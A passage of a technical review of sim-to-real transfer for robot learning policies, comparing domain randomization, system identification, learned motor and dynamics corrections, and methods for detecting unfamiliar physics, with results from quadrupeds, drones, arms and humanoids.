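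Rizvi and Tomar caution that this result may not extend far. Only two parameters were unknown, both were identifiable, and the estimator used the same equations as the hidden pendulum, so randomization had no structural mismatch to compensate for. Policies trained on wide bands may also have needed more than the 75,000 training steps that every policy got, and those bands included pendulums that the motor could hardly control.

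The study treats the choice between measurement and randomization as a way to divide limited robot time, but randomization uses no robot time. An engineer can use every run for measurement and still randomize afterwards. The more useful result is therefore that, after measurement, the best randomization width was zero.

### Real drones need some width

That result didn't hold on racing drones. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, first estimated the parameters of two quadcopters, with 3-inch and 5-inch propellers, from manual flights. They then trained policies with every parameter varied by 0, 10, 20 or 30% around its estimate, plus a general policy with ranges that covered both drones. Each policy flew a figure-eight course three times for 12 seconds. The table gives average rewards, and average speeds in metres per second:

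| Randomization | 3-inch, simulated reward | 3-inch, real reward | 3-inch, real speed | 5-inch, simulated reward | 5-inch, real reward | 5-inch, real speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 8.1 | – | 99.3 | 13.0 | – |
| 10% | 78.0 | 59.7 | 7.1 | 95.4 | 72.2 | 8.7 |
| 20% | 69.7 | 55.6 | 6.5 | 89.6 | 71.3 | 8.1 |
| 30% | 60.6 | 53.6 | 6.4 | 74.1 | 62.9 | 7.0 |
| General | 69.8 | 49.3 | 6.4 | 77.5 | 61.1 | 7.8 |

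Without randomization, the drones soon stopped passing through the gates, even though the simulator used measured values. Randomizing within a 10% band was enough to prevent this. Widening the band from 10% to 30% slowed the small drone by about a tenth and the large one by about a fifth, a loss comparable to the Laikago's when it trained with unneeded randomization.

The difference between simulated and real reward was smallest at 30%, but the real reward was highest at 10%. A policy can transfer almost perfectly and still be slow, so a small reality gap should not be the only goal.

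The general policy flew the large drone faster than the 30% policy, although it was trained on much wider ranges. This may be because the 30% scheme varied each rotor's effect on the drone's rotation separately, so some simulated drones were badly lopsided. In the general scheme, the four rotors' values differed only slightly from a common value. Lee warns that training on implausible combinations of parameters can lead a policy to learn the wrong things, and advises engineers to identify the important dynamics first and then randomize over the remaining uncertainty.

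Ferede and colleagues also gave the network past states and actions, or even the true parameters, and saw no clear improvement in simulation. This is surprising because adaptation has helped four-legged robots, and they suspect that their training was too short or poorly tuned for adaptation to help.

Other machines also needed some randomization. On a physical cart and pole, Xu and Tran varied four parameters by 10%. Their policies trained without randomization failed to swing the pole near upright. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that policies trained without randomization or noise made the real bicycle vibrate and fall immediately. In simulation, such a policy was only slightly slower and survived about as well.

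### The same range can help or harm

How much wider ranges hurt performance also depends on the task. For *Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues built a benchmark in Munich in which a KUKA arm uses two joints to reach a target and stay there. They randomized delay, joint stiffness and damping, and noise. To set each range, they widened it until a policy trained without randomization lost more than 10% of its performance. Some of the resulting ranges were unrealistic, such as delays of up to one second.

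They trained policies with two speed limits for the joints, about 57 and 20 degrees per second, and always tested at 20. The table gives returns on the real arm for the best simulated policy of each kind:

| Training | Faster joints in training | Slower joints in training |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | −142.5 | −129.1 |
| Everything randomized from the start | −109.1 | −197.2 |
| No randomization, then one parameter at a time | −113.0 to −132.7 | −115.2 to −135.2 |

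Full randomization went from best to worst when the joints moved more slowly in training, even though the team had doubled the length of the training episodes to allow for the lower speed. The policy's average return in simulation also fell, from −107 to −210, so it was already learning the task poorly before transfer. With slower joints, the policy takes longer to explore the possible positions, and heavy randomization made this harder still. Starting without randomization and then randomizing one parameter at a time avoided the failure.

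Josifovski and colleagues say more trials are needed to establish statistical significance. An ordinary geometric solver with no learning scored −77.5 on the real arm, better than every policy.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) found that the error in forward speed was lowest with medium randomization ranges, at 0.20 metres per second, compared with 0.35 with narrow ranges and 0.27 with wide ones.

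### Measuring legged robots first

A walking robot has dozens of unknown parameters, and its foot contacts make recordings hard to interpret. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, avoid contact by suspending the robot. They swing its legs through faster and faster motions for about 20 seconds and record the joint angles. A search over 4,096 parallel simulations then fits the inertia, damping, friction and angle offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot. A robot with 12 joints has 49 such parameters, and the search takes 10 to 24 hours on one GPU.

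The team then trained walking policies without randomizing the robot's own dynamics, though they still varied terrain and ground friction and pushed the robot. On the real ANYmal, a policy trained on the unfitted model failed to walk forward, while one trained on the fitted model walked at about 0.85 metres per second when commanded to walk at 1.0. The team has used the method on more than ten other robots, including humanoids. The result shows that ANYmal could walk without randomized dynamics, but it doesn't show whether randomizing around the fitted values would have done harm, because the team didn't train a policy that way.

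ANYmal also used 32% less energy per unit of weight and distance than an earlier ANYmal with an older controller. Bjelonic and colleagues credit the fitted simulator, which let the robot walk with straighter knees. The new policy also used a different reward that included a detailed model of energy losses, so measuring the robot may explain only part of the savings.

Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, did compare measurement with wide randomization. Their four-legged Unitree Go2 carried a 4.7 kg load, about a third of its weight. They recorded it moving on the ground and searched for the body's mass, centre of mass and inertia and for the limits of its motors. In a second round, they chose walking commands that would reveal more about these parameters. The table gives errors on the real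 robot relative to the default model:

| Training | Forward jump | Turning jump | Following a speed | Tilting the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default model, modest ranges | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Default model, wide ranges | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| Measured once, modest ranges | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Measured twice, modest ranges | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Wide ranges made the jumps much less accurate but helped with tilting. There they worked better than the first round of measurement, probably because the first recordings contained too little tilting to identify the relevant parameters. Since the measured policies were still trained with modest ranges, these results support measuring and then randomizing a little, but they don't include a test of measuring without randomizing.

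Measurement can also backfire if the model has the wrong form. A real motor delivers less than the commanded torque at high loads, which the team modelled as

$$\tau_{\text{motor}} = \kappa \tanh\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\kappa}\right)$$

With κ at 30 newton-metres, a commanded torque of 10 yields 9.6, but a commanded torque of 30 yields only 22.8. Using separate values of κ for the hip, thigh and calf motors cut the forward-jump error to 0.55 times the error with an ideal motor. Scaling every torque by a constant factor instead raised it to 1.30 times the ideal-motor error.

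### Motions that tell parameters apart

The second round of measurement relies on Fisher information, which grows with how strongly a small change in the parameters would change the recorded motion. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, point out that more total information doesn't guarantee that each parameter is identifiable. In their simplest example, a command u moves a system forward with strength θ, and damping φ slows it in proportion to its speed v. If the estimate of the damping is wrong, the resulting average error in θ is

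$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta] - \theta = (\hat\varphi - \varphi)\,\frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sum_t u_t^2}$$

Suppose the command and the speed are both 1 throughout. The fraction is then 1, so a damping estimate that is 0.1 too high makes the strength estimate 0.1 too high as well. The errors cancel, and the simulator reproduces the recording perfectly even though both values are wrong. If the system gets strong commands while it is slow and coasts while it is fast, the fraction is close to zero and the strength estimate is nearly right.

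Shin and colleagues look for such motions automatically, dividing each recording into segments that can focus on different parameters. In a sim-to-sim test with 50 unknown parameters on a Go2, policies trained on the default model fell in 22.4% of trials. Measuring the parameters with ordinary walking commands reduced this to 2.6%, which was most of the improvement. Sobanbabu and colleagues' method reduced it to 1.8%, and the new method to 0.7%. On a real Booster K1 humanoid, the new method predicted motion better than the others, but the team reports only limited improvement in control.

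*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) addresses the growing divergence between simulated and real runs that hampered DROID. The method compares how often each joint angle, joint speed and action occurs in simulated and real runs, ignoring the order in which the values were recorded. For each joint, this means sorting both sets of values and averaging the differences between them. The method needs no cameras around the robot. Dao and Fern used less than five minutes of recordings from a real Go2 to train small networks that correct the simulated joint torques. A policy retrained in the corrected simulator drifted off course much less.

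### When a less accurate simulator trains a better policy

A fitted value can be useful without being physically accurate. In one of Bjelonic and colleagues' robots, the fitted inertia of a hip joint was about four times the expected value, partly because it compensated for an error in the leg's modelled weight distribution. The simulated leg still moved like the real one.

Ren, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *AdaptSim*, go further and drop the goal of matching the real motion. They choose simulator parameters only by how well the resulting policy does the task. BayRn has the same goal but needs many real trials, so AdaptSim first practises the search in simulation:

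1. Pick a random simulator to play the part of the real world.
2. Train a task policy on the current randomization distribution and run it in that simulator.
3. Let a second network examine the run and shift the average of each parameter up or down, or leave it. This network's reward is the task policy's score in the simulator from step 1.

After many rounds of practice, the second network adjusts the parameters using a few trials on the real robot. In a task where an arm pushes a bottle to a target, AdaptSim needed 16 real trials to score about 0.83. Learning directly from real pushes took 40 trials to reach the same score, and Bayesian optimization, the kind of search BayRn uses, reached 0.65 after 24 trials.

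The clearest case is a task in which the arm scoops thin slices of toy cucumber off a table with a spatula. BayesSim, which matches simulated motion to real motion, set the simulated shape to a cylinder, which resembles a slice. The resulting policy failed completely. AdaptSim set the shape to an ellipsoid, and its policy succeeded in 60% of trials, though each food had only five trials. This policy lifted the spatula late, which kept the slice from slipping off.

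The same thing happened in simulation with a double pendulum. Ren and colleagues tested four target systems with some parameters outside the range available to the methods. BayesSim's parameters reproduced the motion more closely in all four, but AdaptSim's policies scored higher. In the most extreme case, AdaptSim scored 0.95 and BayesSim scored 0.23.

These results are compatible with the pendulum study. When the target system was within the simulator's range, BayesSim did about as well as AdaptSim on the bottle task (0.98 against 0.95), and uniform randomization scored far lower, at 0.68. Rizvi and Tomar likewise attribute the apparent disagreement to whether the simulator can represent the real system. AdaptSim also has limits, because its second network can only make good adjustments for motions similar to those it was trained on. AdaptSim had no advantage in scooping up real Brussels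 sprouts, which Ren and colleagues give as an example of a target too far from anything in the simulator.

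## When the real robot lies outside the training range

In 2019 OpenAI reran its 2018 block-turning policy, unchanged, on a robot hand that the team had since modified. The policy had averaged 18.8 targets in a row over ten trials in 2018. It now averaged 4.0, and the median fell from 13 to 2. Akkaya and colleagues write that this is "presumably" because both the hand and the simulator had changed.

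The team changed the simulator after the policy had finished training, so that change can't have caused the drop on the real hand. It can only explain a smaller drop in simulated trials, from 43.4 targets to 33.8. The team had also changed the hardware, covering more of each fingertip with rubber for a better grip, fitting a larger pulley at the wrist and upgrading the parts that keep the tendons tight. It had manually set each motor's torque limit to the lowest value that still let the hand reach its commanded positions.

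Any of these changes could have hurt the policy, and so could ordinary wear. The team didn't undo the changes one at a time, so the re-run can't show which one mattered, or whether any single parameter was outside its training range. Chance is a less likely explanation, since the drop is about 2.6 times its standard error. Training a new policy on the old ranges in the improved simulator didn't help (2.7 targets), but automatic domain randomization did.

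A policy can encounter unfamiliar physics in at least four ways. A parameter's real value can lie outside its training range, the simulator can lack an effect, the real values can combine in a way that almost never occurred in training, or the physics can change while the robot is running. A remedy for one may not help with another.

### A load three times the training maximum

*GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested the first case on a real Unitree Go2. The policies were trained on flat, solid ground with a body mass between 1 kg below and 3 kg above normal. The robot then had to walk six metres with a 9 kg payload. A teacher-student policy, which inferred the physics from recent movements, failed in all five trials. Another policy, trained on the same range of masses against an adversary that pushed the robot's body, succeeded in all five.

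In simulation, the team moved conditions away from the training range in two steps. The moderate step was a 6 kg load, a 5° slope, 5 cm bumps or a locked back hip, and the large step was a 9 kg load, a 10° slope, 10 cm bumps or a random locked joint. The scores measure how well the robot followed the commanded speed, with 1 as the maximum:

| Training | Inside the range | Moderately outside | Far outside |
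|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Teacher and student | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Adversary | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GRAM (adversary, teacher and student) | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

On average, performance declines gradually at the edge of the range rather than dropping suddenly. But the average can decline gradually even if individual robots fail suddenly, as long as falls become more frequent. Each column also combines four disturbances. The Laikago study increased one disturbance at a time but recorded only the point at which the robot lost its balance, so it can't show how well the robot was walking just before that.

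Both patterns have occurred on real or simulated robots. The quadrotor with more than twice the maximum training thrust failed gradually, staying stable but flying at the wrong height. The Go2 worked at 3 kg and never reached the goal at 9 kg, but the real trials don't show where between the two it began to fail.

How far a value lies outside the training range does not, by itself, reliably predict how well a policy will perform. The A1 with Rapid Motor Adaptation carried 12 kg, which was its own weight and twice its training maximum. But it had trained on uneven ground, while the Go2 had trained only on flat ground, and learning to cope with bumps may also help with a heavy load. When Queeney and colleagues extended the training range to 9 kg, the teacher-student policy was the best performer with that load in simulation. If the load is foreseeable, extending the range is the obvious remedy.

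### Effects that no parameter setting can produce

The second kind of failure is structural mismatch, and here extending the ranges can't help. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* explains why by writing randomization as an extra torque on the joints:

$$F_0(s,\ddot q) = \tau_{\text{motor}} + \tau_{\text{extra}}(s;\xi)$$

Here s is the robot's state, $\ddot q$ is the acceleration of its joints and $\tau_{\text{motor}}$ is the motor torque. $F_0$ is the sum of the default simulator's terms for inertia, velocity-dependent forces, gravity and ground contact, and $\tau_{\text{extra}}$ contains everything that changes when the program draws new parameters ξ. Randomization can produce only the extra torques that the simulator's formulas allow.

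Gearbox friction, for example, is often highest just as a joint begins to move and drops as the joint speeds up, which engineers call Stribeck friction. Suppose a real joint has 1.0 newton-metre of friction at 0.1 radians per second and 0.6 at 0.5 radians per second, while the simulator uses the formula c + d × speed, where d is the damping coefficient. Matching both values requires c = 1.1 and d = −1. Negative damping would make the joint speed up by itself, so no engineer would include it in a range, and with d at zero or above, simulated friction can never fall as speed rises.

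The same work also lists hysteresis, in which gears and springs can respond differently depending on which way they last moved, and cogging, in which a motor's magnets can pull the joint towards certain angles. A motor-strength parameter scales every torque by the same factor, so it can't reproduce the pull from cogging, which changes direction every few degrees. Some simulators can represent soft contact but don't let the program change the softness during training.

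A poor motor model can make a policy fail on the real robot, as happened with ANYmal. Its motors drive the joints through springs, so the delay between command and torque depends on the size of the movement. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained one policy with ideal motors and another with a detailed hand-built motor model that they had tuned for more than a week. With either policy, the real robot shook violently and fell before completing a step.

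Both policies had trained with randomized masses, centres of mass and joint positions, but this did not make up for the wrong motors. The team doesn't report trying very wide ranges for motor delay and damping, which might have helped somewhat.

A policy can still transfer when the simulator omits some physical effects. In OpenAI's 2018 simulator, the two outer joints of each finger bent by roughly the same amount, whereas in the real hand the joint nearer the palm bends first. The policy still averaged 18.8 targets on the real hand.

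### Combinations that training almost never draws

Even if every real value lies inside its range, the combination may be one that training practically never produced. For the Go2, Queeney and colleagues varied the strength of each of the 12 motors between 80% and 120%. Suppose the program draws the 12 values independently, and a nearly empty battery then weakens all the real motors to 85% or less. The chance of drawing 12 such values at once is

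$$\left(\frac{0.85-0.80}{1.20-0.80}\right)^{12} = \left(\frac{1}{8}\right)^{12} \approx \frac{1}{69\ \text{billion}}$$

In about 95% of the simulated robots, the average motor strength would be between 93% and 107%. The policy would therefore get plenty of practice with robots that have a few weak joints, but almost none with robots that are weak in every joint. To prevent this, the program could first draw one strength for the whole robot and then vary each motor slightly around it, much as the general training scheme for racing drones did with each drone's four rotors.

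Real-robot reports that isolate this failure are hard to find, because nobody knows the true value of every parameter after a robot falls. The nearest evidence is from simulation, where Vinitsky and colleagues trained a policy for the four-legged Ant with randomization, and it lost almost half its return on friction combinations left out of training. But a policy trained without randomization lost about as much, so these combinations may have been harder to walk with.

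Trying to cover all combinations of parameters also causes problems. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) varied between 31 and 67 parameters for a robot arm and found that certain combinations made the simulator behave destructively, which greatly hurt learning. The effect of each parameter depended on all the others, so adjusting the ranges one by one was slow. Lee recommends testing a finished policy on held-out parameter settings. These could include combinations likely on the real robot, such as 12 weak motors.

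### Changes while the robot is running

Queeney and colleagues also had the Go2 walk onto a slippery whiteboard and from a ramp onto foam. The teacher-student policy succeeded in two of five trials on the whiteboard and none on the foam. Many failures occurred when the surface changed, for example as the robot first stepped onto the foam.

Low friction alone probably doesn't explain the falls on the whiteboard, because the training range went down to 5% of normal friction. The sudden change is a likelier cause. This policy estimates the physics from its last 16 steps, about a third of a second, and at the moment of slipping most of those readings still come from firm ground. (The foam is a less clear case, since training had only solid ground and soft contact was therefore missing too.)

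Heat and wear also change a robot's physics. When Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid jumping and kicking for *ASAP*, the joint motors quickly overheated, and two robots broke. The team doesn't report how much worse the policies performed as the motors warmed up.

Hwangbo and colleagues, however, report that all their ANYmal policies continued to perform robustly despite slow wear, though they give no success rates. They used the same policies for more than three months on a heavily used robot, which in that time gained about 2 kg in some configurations and received a new drive with a spring three times stiffer than the original. The results for OpenAI's hand are better measured, but its grip and tendons were also deliberately changed, and it had to hold on to a loose object.

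### Random forces in place of random parameters

One remedy is to keep the simulator's parameters fixed and apply random forces instead. Valassakis and colleagues compared this with ordinary randomization on a seven-jointed Sawyer arm. At every simulation step, the program adds a random force to each joint and to each direction in which the object can move. The forces average zero, and the engineer only has to choose how large they can be.

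The arm had three tasks. It had to bring its end within 1 cm of a target, push a puck to within 3 cm of a target, or tilt a cardboard plate so that a puck slid to a target. These are the results on the real arm for policies without memory:

| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding | Puck fell off the plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 19% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| Random parameters | 62% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
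| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% | 57% |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delays | 71% | 38% | 0% | 14% |

Reaching and pushing had 21 trials per policy, but sliding had seven, so the 14% success rate in sliding is a single success. In pushing, the difference between random forces (17 successes) and random parameters (7) is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference in reaching could be chance. In sliding, the policy trained with random parameters kept the puck on the plate but never got it to the target, while the policy trained with random forces made riskier movements.

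Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces work at least as well as random parameters when there is little time for tuning. They tuned the forces within a few hours and the parameter ranges over several days, and allowed at most two further adjustments after training. OpenAI tuned its ranges for months. The pushing policy trained with random parameters succeeded in only 55% of simulated trials, so it had not learned the task well even before transfer.

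With random parameters, the policy with memory reached its target in only 14% of real trials on this arm, compared with 62% for the policy without memory. On Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing arm, by contrast, the policy with memory did best. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that their episodes of six to eight seconds may have been too short for a policy to infer the physics, or that their networks needed more tuning.

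Random forces teach a policy to recover from small deviations whatever their cause, so they may help with effects that the simulator lacks. They are a poor substitute for simulating a lasting change such as a new load. A 9 kg payload constantly pulls the robot down with about 88 newtons. Random forces of up to 88 newtons that push up or down and change at each step mostly cancel, and their average over 100 steps is typically about 5 newtons.

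The work on joint torques avoids this problem by making the disturbance depend on the robot's state. It adds torques to the joints using an untrained network with new random weights in each episode. OpenAI's training for the Rubik's cube also used such a network. Within an episode, the same state always produces the same torque, so the disturbance can resemble a steady load or a joint that sticks at certain angles.

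TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid, reportedly coped better with unfamiliar friction and other mismatches after training with this method than after ordinary randomization. The method uses no recordings from the robot, so it works only if some of the random networks happen to resemble the real mismatch. An engineer also has to set the largest allowed torque, and training does not cover stronger effects.

### Disturbances left out of training on purpose

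Random forces are useful only if practice with one disturbance also helps with others. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this directly outside robotics in *AgentRobustBench*, applying domain randomization to language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They trained a small model on requests with typing errors, duplicate tool names and misleading tool descriptions, but never on tools that return an error. In the test, the first call always failed, for example with a timeout, and the model had to recover on its next turn.

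These errors lowered the randomized model's accuracy by 23.1 percentage points, compared with 31.5 for a model trained the same way on clean data. The randomized model failed 702 tests, compared with 808 for the clean-data model. It made no second call in about 240 of its failures, compared with 380, and a wrong second call in about 460, compared with 428. Zhou and colleagues therefore think training made the model more persistent, but these counts aren't evidence that it chose its second call any better.

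The original model, before either kind of training, lost only 23.7 points. Part of what randomization did may have been to avoid a weakness that training on clean data introduces. (The randomized model was still the most accurate of the three after an error.)

In a second test, the team left one group of disturbances out of training: changes to the tool names and descriptions that help a model choose between tools. Accuracy under these disturbances was 18.8% after training without any disturbances, 23.0% after training on other disturbances, and 30.3% when training included them. Training on other disturbances thus gave a bit more than a third of the improvement gained by including them.

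Something similar may explain why the Go2 policy trained against pushes could carry 9 kg. A push and a heavy load both require the robot to regain its balance, so a wide, careful stance helps with either. Training against pushes would presumably help less with a miscalibrated joint sensor.

### Learning the motor from recordings

For ANYmal, Hwangbo and colleagues used a small network to replace the part of the simulator that they couldn't model. The network predicts each joint's torque from how far the joint is from its target angle and how fast it is moving, now and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. The earlier readings matter because the spring and the motor's internal controller have states that no sensor measures. Ordinary physics equations still simulate the rigid body and its contact with the ground.

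The team recorded the training data in less than four minutes. The robot repeatedly lifted its feet and set them back on the ground, at between 1 and 25 cycles per second, while someone disturbed it by hand. Measuring 12 identical motors 400 times per second produced more than a million samples. The recordings had to cover a wide range of frequencies, or the simulated robot developed unnatural oscillations.

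| Motor model | Average torque error, held-out recordings | Average torque error, trained walking policies |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal motor | 3.55 Nm | 5.74 Nm |
| Learned network | 0.74 Nm | 0.97 Nm |

With the learned motors, ANYmal walked on command and ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record. It also got up from all nine positions the team placed it in, including one almost upside down. The policies with the other motor models could not take a step, which is very strong evidence that those motor models had prevented transfer. The team still randomized the body, for instance by varying masses by 15% either way.

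A learned motor model also has a training range. The network's error was about 30% higher on the trained policies' movements than on recordings like those it had learned from. The approach also needs torque measurements, which many robots can't provide, and it assumes that the motors don't affect one another. It wouldn't have helped with the Go2's payload, because nothing was wrong with that robot's motors.

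### Correcting the simulator with real runs

ASAP corrects the motion of a whole robot without requiring torque sensors. Gao and colleagues first train a policy in simulation to imitate human movements, with some randomization, and then proceed as follows:

1. They run the policy on the real robot and record its states s and actions a.
2. In simulation, they start from the recorded states and apply the recorded actions plus a correction Δ. A second network learns which corrections make the simulated robot move like the real one.
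3. They add the finished correction network to the simulator and train the policy further.
4. They run the new policy on the robot without the correction network.

The corrected simulator computes the next state as

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \Delta(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

For example, if the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, Δ reduces the leg movements until the simulated robot also fails to jump. The policy then has to learn a jump that works with weak motors.

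A sim-to-sim test shows how much a learned correction can improve on measuring parameters alone. The team recorded motions in one simulator and replayed them in another, where the average position error after one second was 81 mm. Adjusting the body's mass, its centre of mass and the joint gains reduced the error only to 78 mm, while the learned correction reduced it to 38 mm. These three groups of parameters clearly couldn't account for most of the difference between the simulators, though other parameters might have explained more of it.

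The effect on finished policies depended on how hard the motion was. When the team moved policies to a third simulator, adjusted parameters and the learned correction worked about equally well for easy motions, with errors of 127 and 125 mm. For hard motions, the error was 175 mm without any adjustment, 186 mm with adjusted parameters and 129 mm with the learned correction.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether random noise would work as well as the correction. Adding noise to the actions during further training reduced the error, but only to 150 or 173 mm (the paper gives both figures), compared with 126 mm with the correction. The comparison somewhat favored the correction, because the noise always shifted the actions in the same direction instead of averaging zero.

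On the real G1, the team recorded 100 motions and corrected only the four ankle joints, where a mechanical linkage is hard to simulate. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded motions, and the robots were already overheating and breaking. The average position error fell from 61 to 50 mm for a kick and from 159 to 112 mm for a one-legged balancing move that wasn't in the recordings. The real tests included only the uncorrected policy for comparison, so they don't show whether better parameter estimates would have helped as much.

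A correction to the actions can only produce effects that the joints could cause. It can change how hard a leg pushes, but it can't pull on the torso the way a heavy backpack does, though it may imitate part of the result. The correction is also specific to the robot's condition during the recordings, so a motor that later runs hot requires new recordings.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, remove the first restriction by learning a model of the robot's entire motion. They train this model alongside the policy in a randomized simulator, then adjust it with recordings from the real robot in its new condition. The policy then trains further inside the adjusted model. They argue that more data can't fix ordinary parameter estimation when the equations lack the relevant effect. They report competitive results on a real two-legged robot that carried up to 80% of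 its own weight and walked on an oiled floor.

A policy can exploit errors in a learned model just as it can in a simulator, and Singh's 18 retrained networks showed that better predictions don't guarantee better policies. To guard against this, Dai and colleagues record several policies, including earlier versions and noisy ones, so that the data covers more than one way of walking. Their model also makes several predictions at once, and disagreement between them marks situations that the policy should avoid. But the robot has to stay upright under its new load long enough to be recorded. A policy that makes the robot fall at the first step, like those trained for ANYmal with the wrong motors, would provide very little data.

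### Recognizing unfamiliar physics

Making new recordings takes too long when a robot steps onto foam and has to respond within a fraction of a second. In GRAM, the policy itself detects unfamiliar physics and becomes more cautious. As in other teacher-student methods, a network uses the robot's history to estimate a short list of numbers, z, that describe the current physics. GRAM also feeds random numbers into this network and trains it to give the same estimate for a familiar history whatever those numbers are. For unfamiliar histories, the estimates tend to scatter.

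At each step, the program makes eight estimates and computes their mean $\hat\mu$ and total variance $\hat\sigma^2$. The policy then receives

$$\hat z = \alpha\,\hat\mu, \qquad \alpha = \exp\!\big(-\beta\,\max(0,\;\hat\sigma^2-\delta)\big)$$

When the estimates agree, α is 1 and the policy adapts as usual. When they vary widely, α and $\hat z$ both approach 0. The policy received $\hat z = 0$ whenever it trained against the adversary, so it learned to respond to this value with a cautious gait that withstands pushes.

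Queeney and colleagues set δ and β after training, using simulated runs within the training range. They choose δ so that 90% of the variances lie below it, and β so that α is 0.01 at the 99th percentile. If the 90th and 99th percentiles were 0.10 and 0.20, β would be about 46, and a variance of 0.15 would give an α of 0.1. The policy therefore becomes at least slightly more cautious in about one step in ten, even within the training range.

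| Real Go2 | GRAM | Adversary only | Teacher and student only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg payload | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Slippery whiteboard | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ramp to foam | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Average time in four milder tests | 8.2 s | 8.7 s | 9.4 s |

The policy trained only against the adversary failed when its wide gait got the robot stuck. GRAM avoided this and was also the fastest in the milder tests, so its caution did little to slow the robot.

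The detector's contribution to this is less clear. In simulation, the same combined training without the detector scored 0.80 moderately outside the range and 0.55 far outside, compared with 0.79 and 0.58 for the full method. Most of the improvement over plain randomization therefore seems to come from training against pushes, with detection adding a little in the hardest conditions. The team did not test the version without a detector on the real robot.

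This kind of detector responds to unusual movements, so it can also miss a problem, such as a worn part that hasn't yet changed how the robot moves. The cautious gait was trained with pushes, and Queeney and colleagues expect failures in extreme conditions that these pushes don't represent.

### Deciding when to stop

If caution isn't enough, the policy can stop. One imitation-learning method stops when any of a few alternative policies disagrees with the policy in use. Goel and colleagues require that such a rule rarely stop the policy under familiar dynamics, and that under new dynamics the policy do almost as well as the expert until it stops. With only one of these requirements, a rule could pass by always stopping or by never stopping.

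A small number of alternatives is enough, for a reason that has nothing to do with the physics. Imagine drawing K alternatives and the expert at random from the same pool of policies. In any run, each of these K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the policy in use. The chance that the expert disagrees before all the alternatives is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{K+1}$$

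or 5% with 19 alternatives. The actual expert is a fixed policy rather than a random draw, but Goel and colleagues prove that a suitable random choice of alternatives achieves nearly the same protection against every policy in the pool. The number needed doesn't grow with the length of the run.

The guarantee is difficult to use for transfer from simulation. The method needs recordings of the expert under the new dynamics, but an expert policy trained in simulation may fail on the real robot before it produces any useful ones. For a robot arm, a person could supply the recordings by guiding it by hand, and the arm can usually stop safely where it is. A walking robot would need a separate policy for stopping or lowering itself to the ground, and that policy would have to work under the same unfamiliar dynamics, where the guarantee no longer applies.
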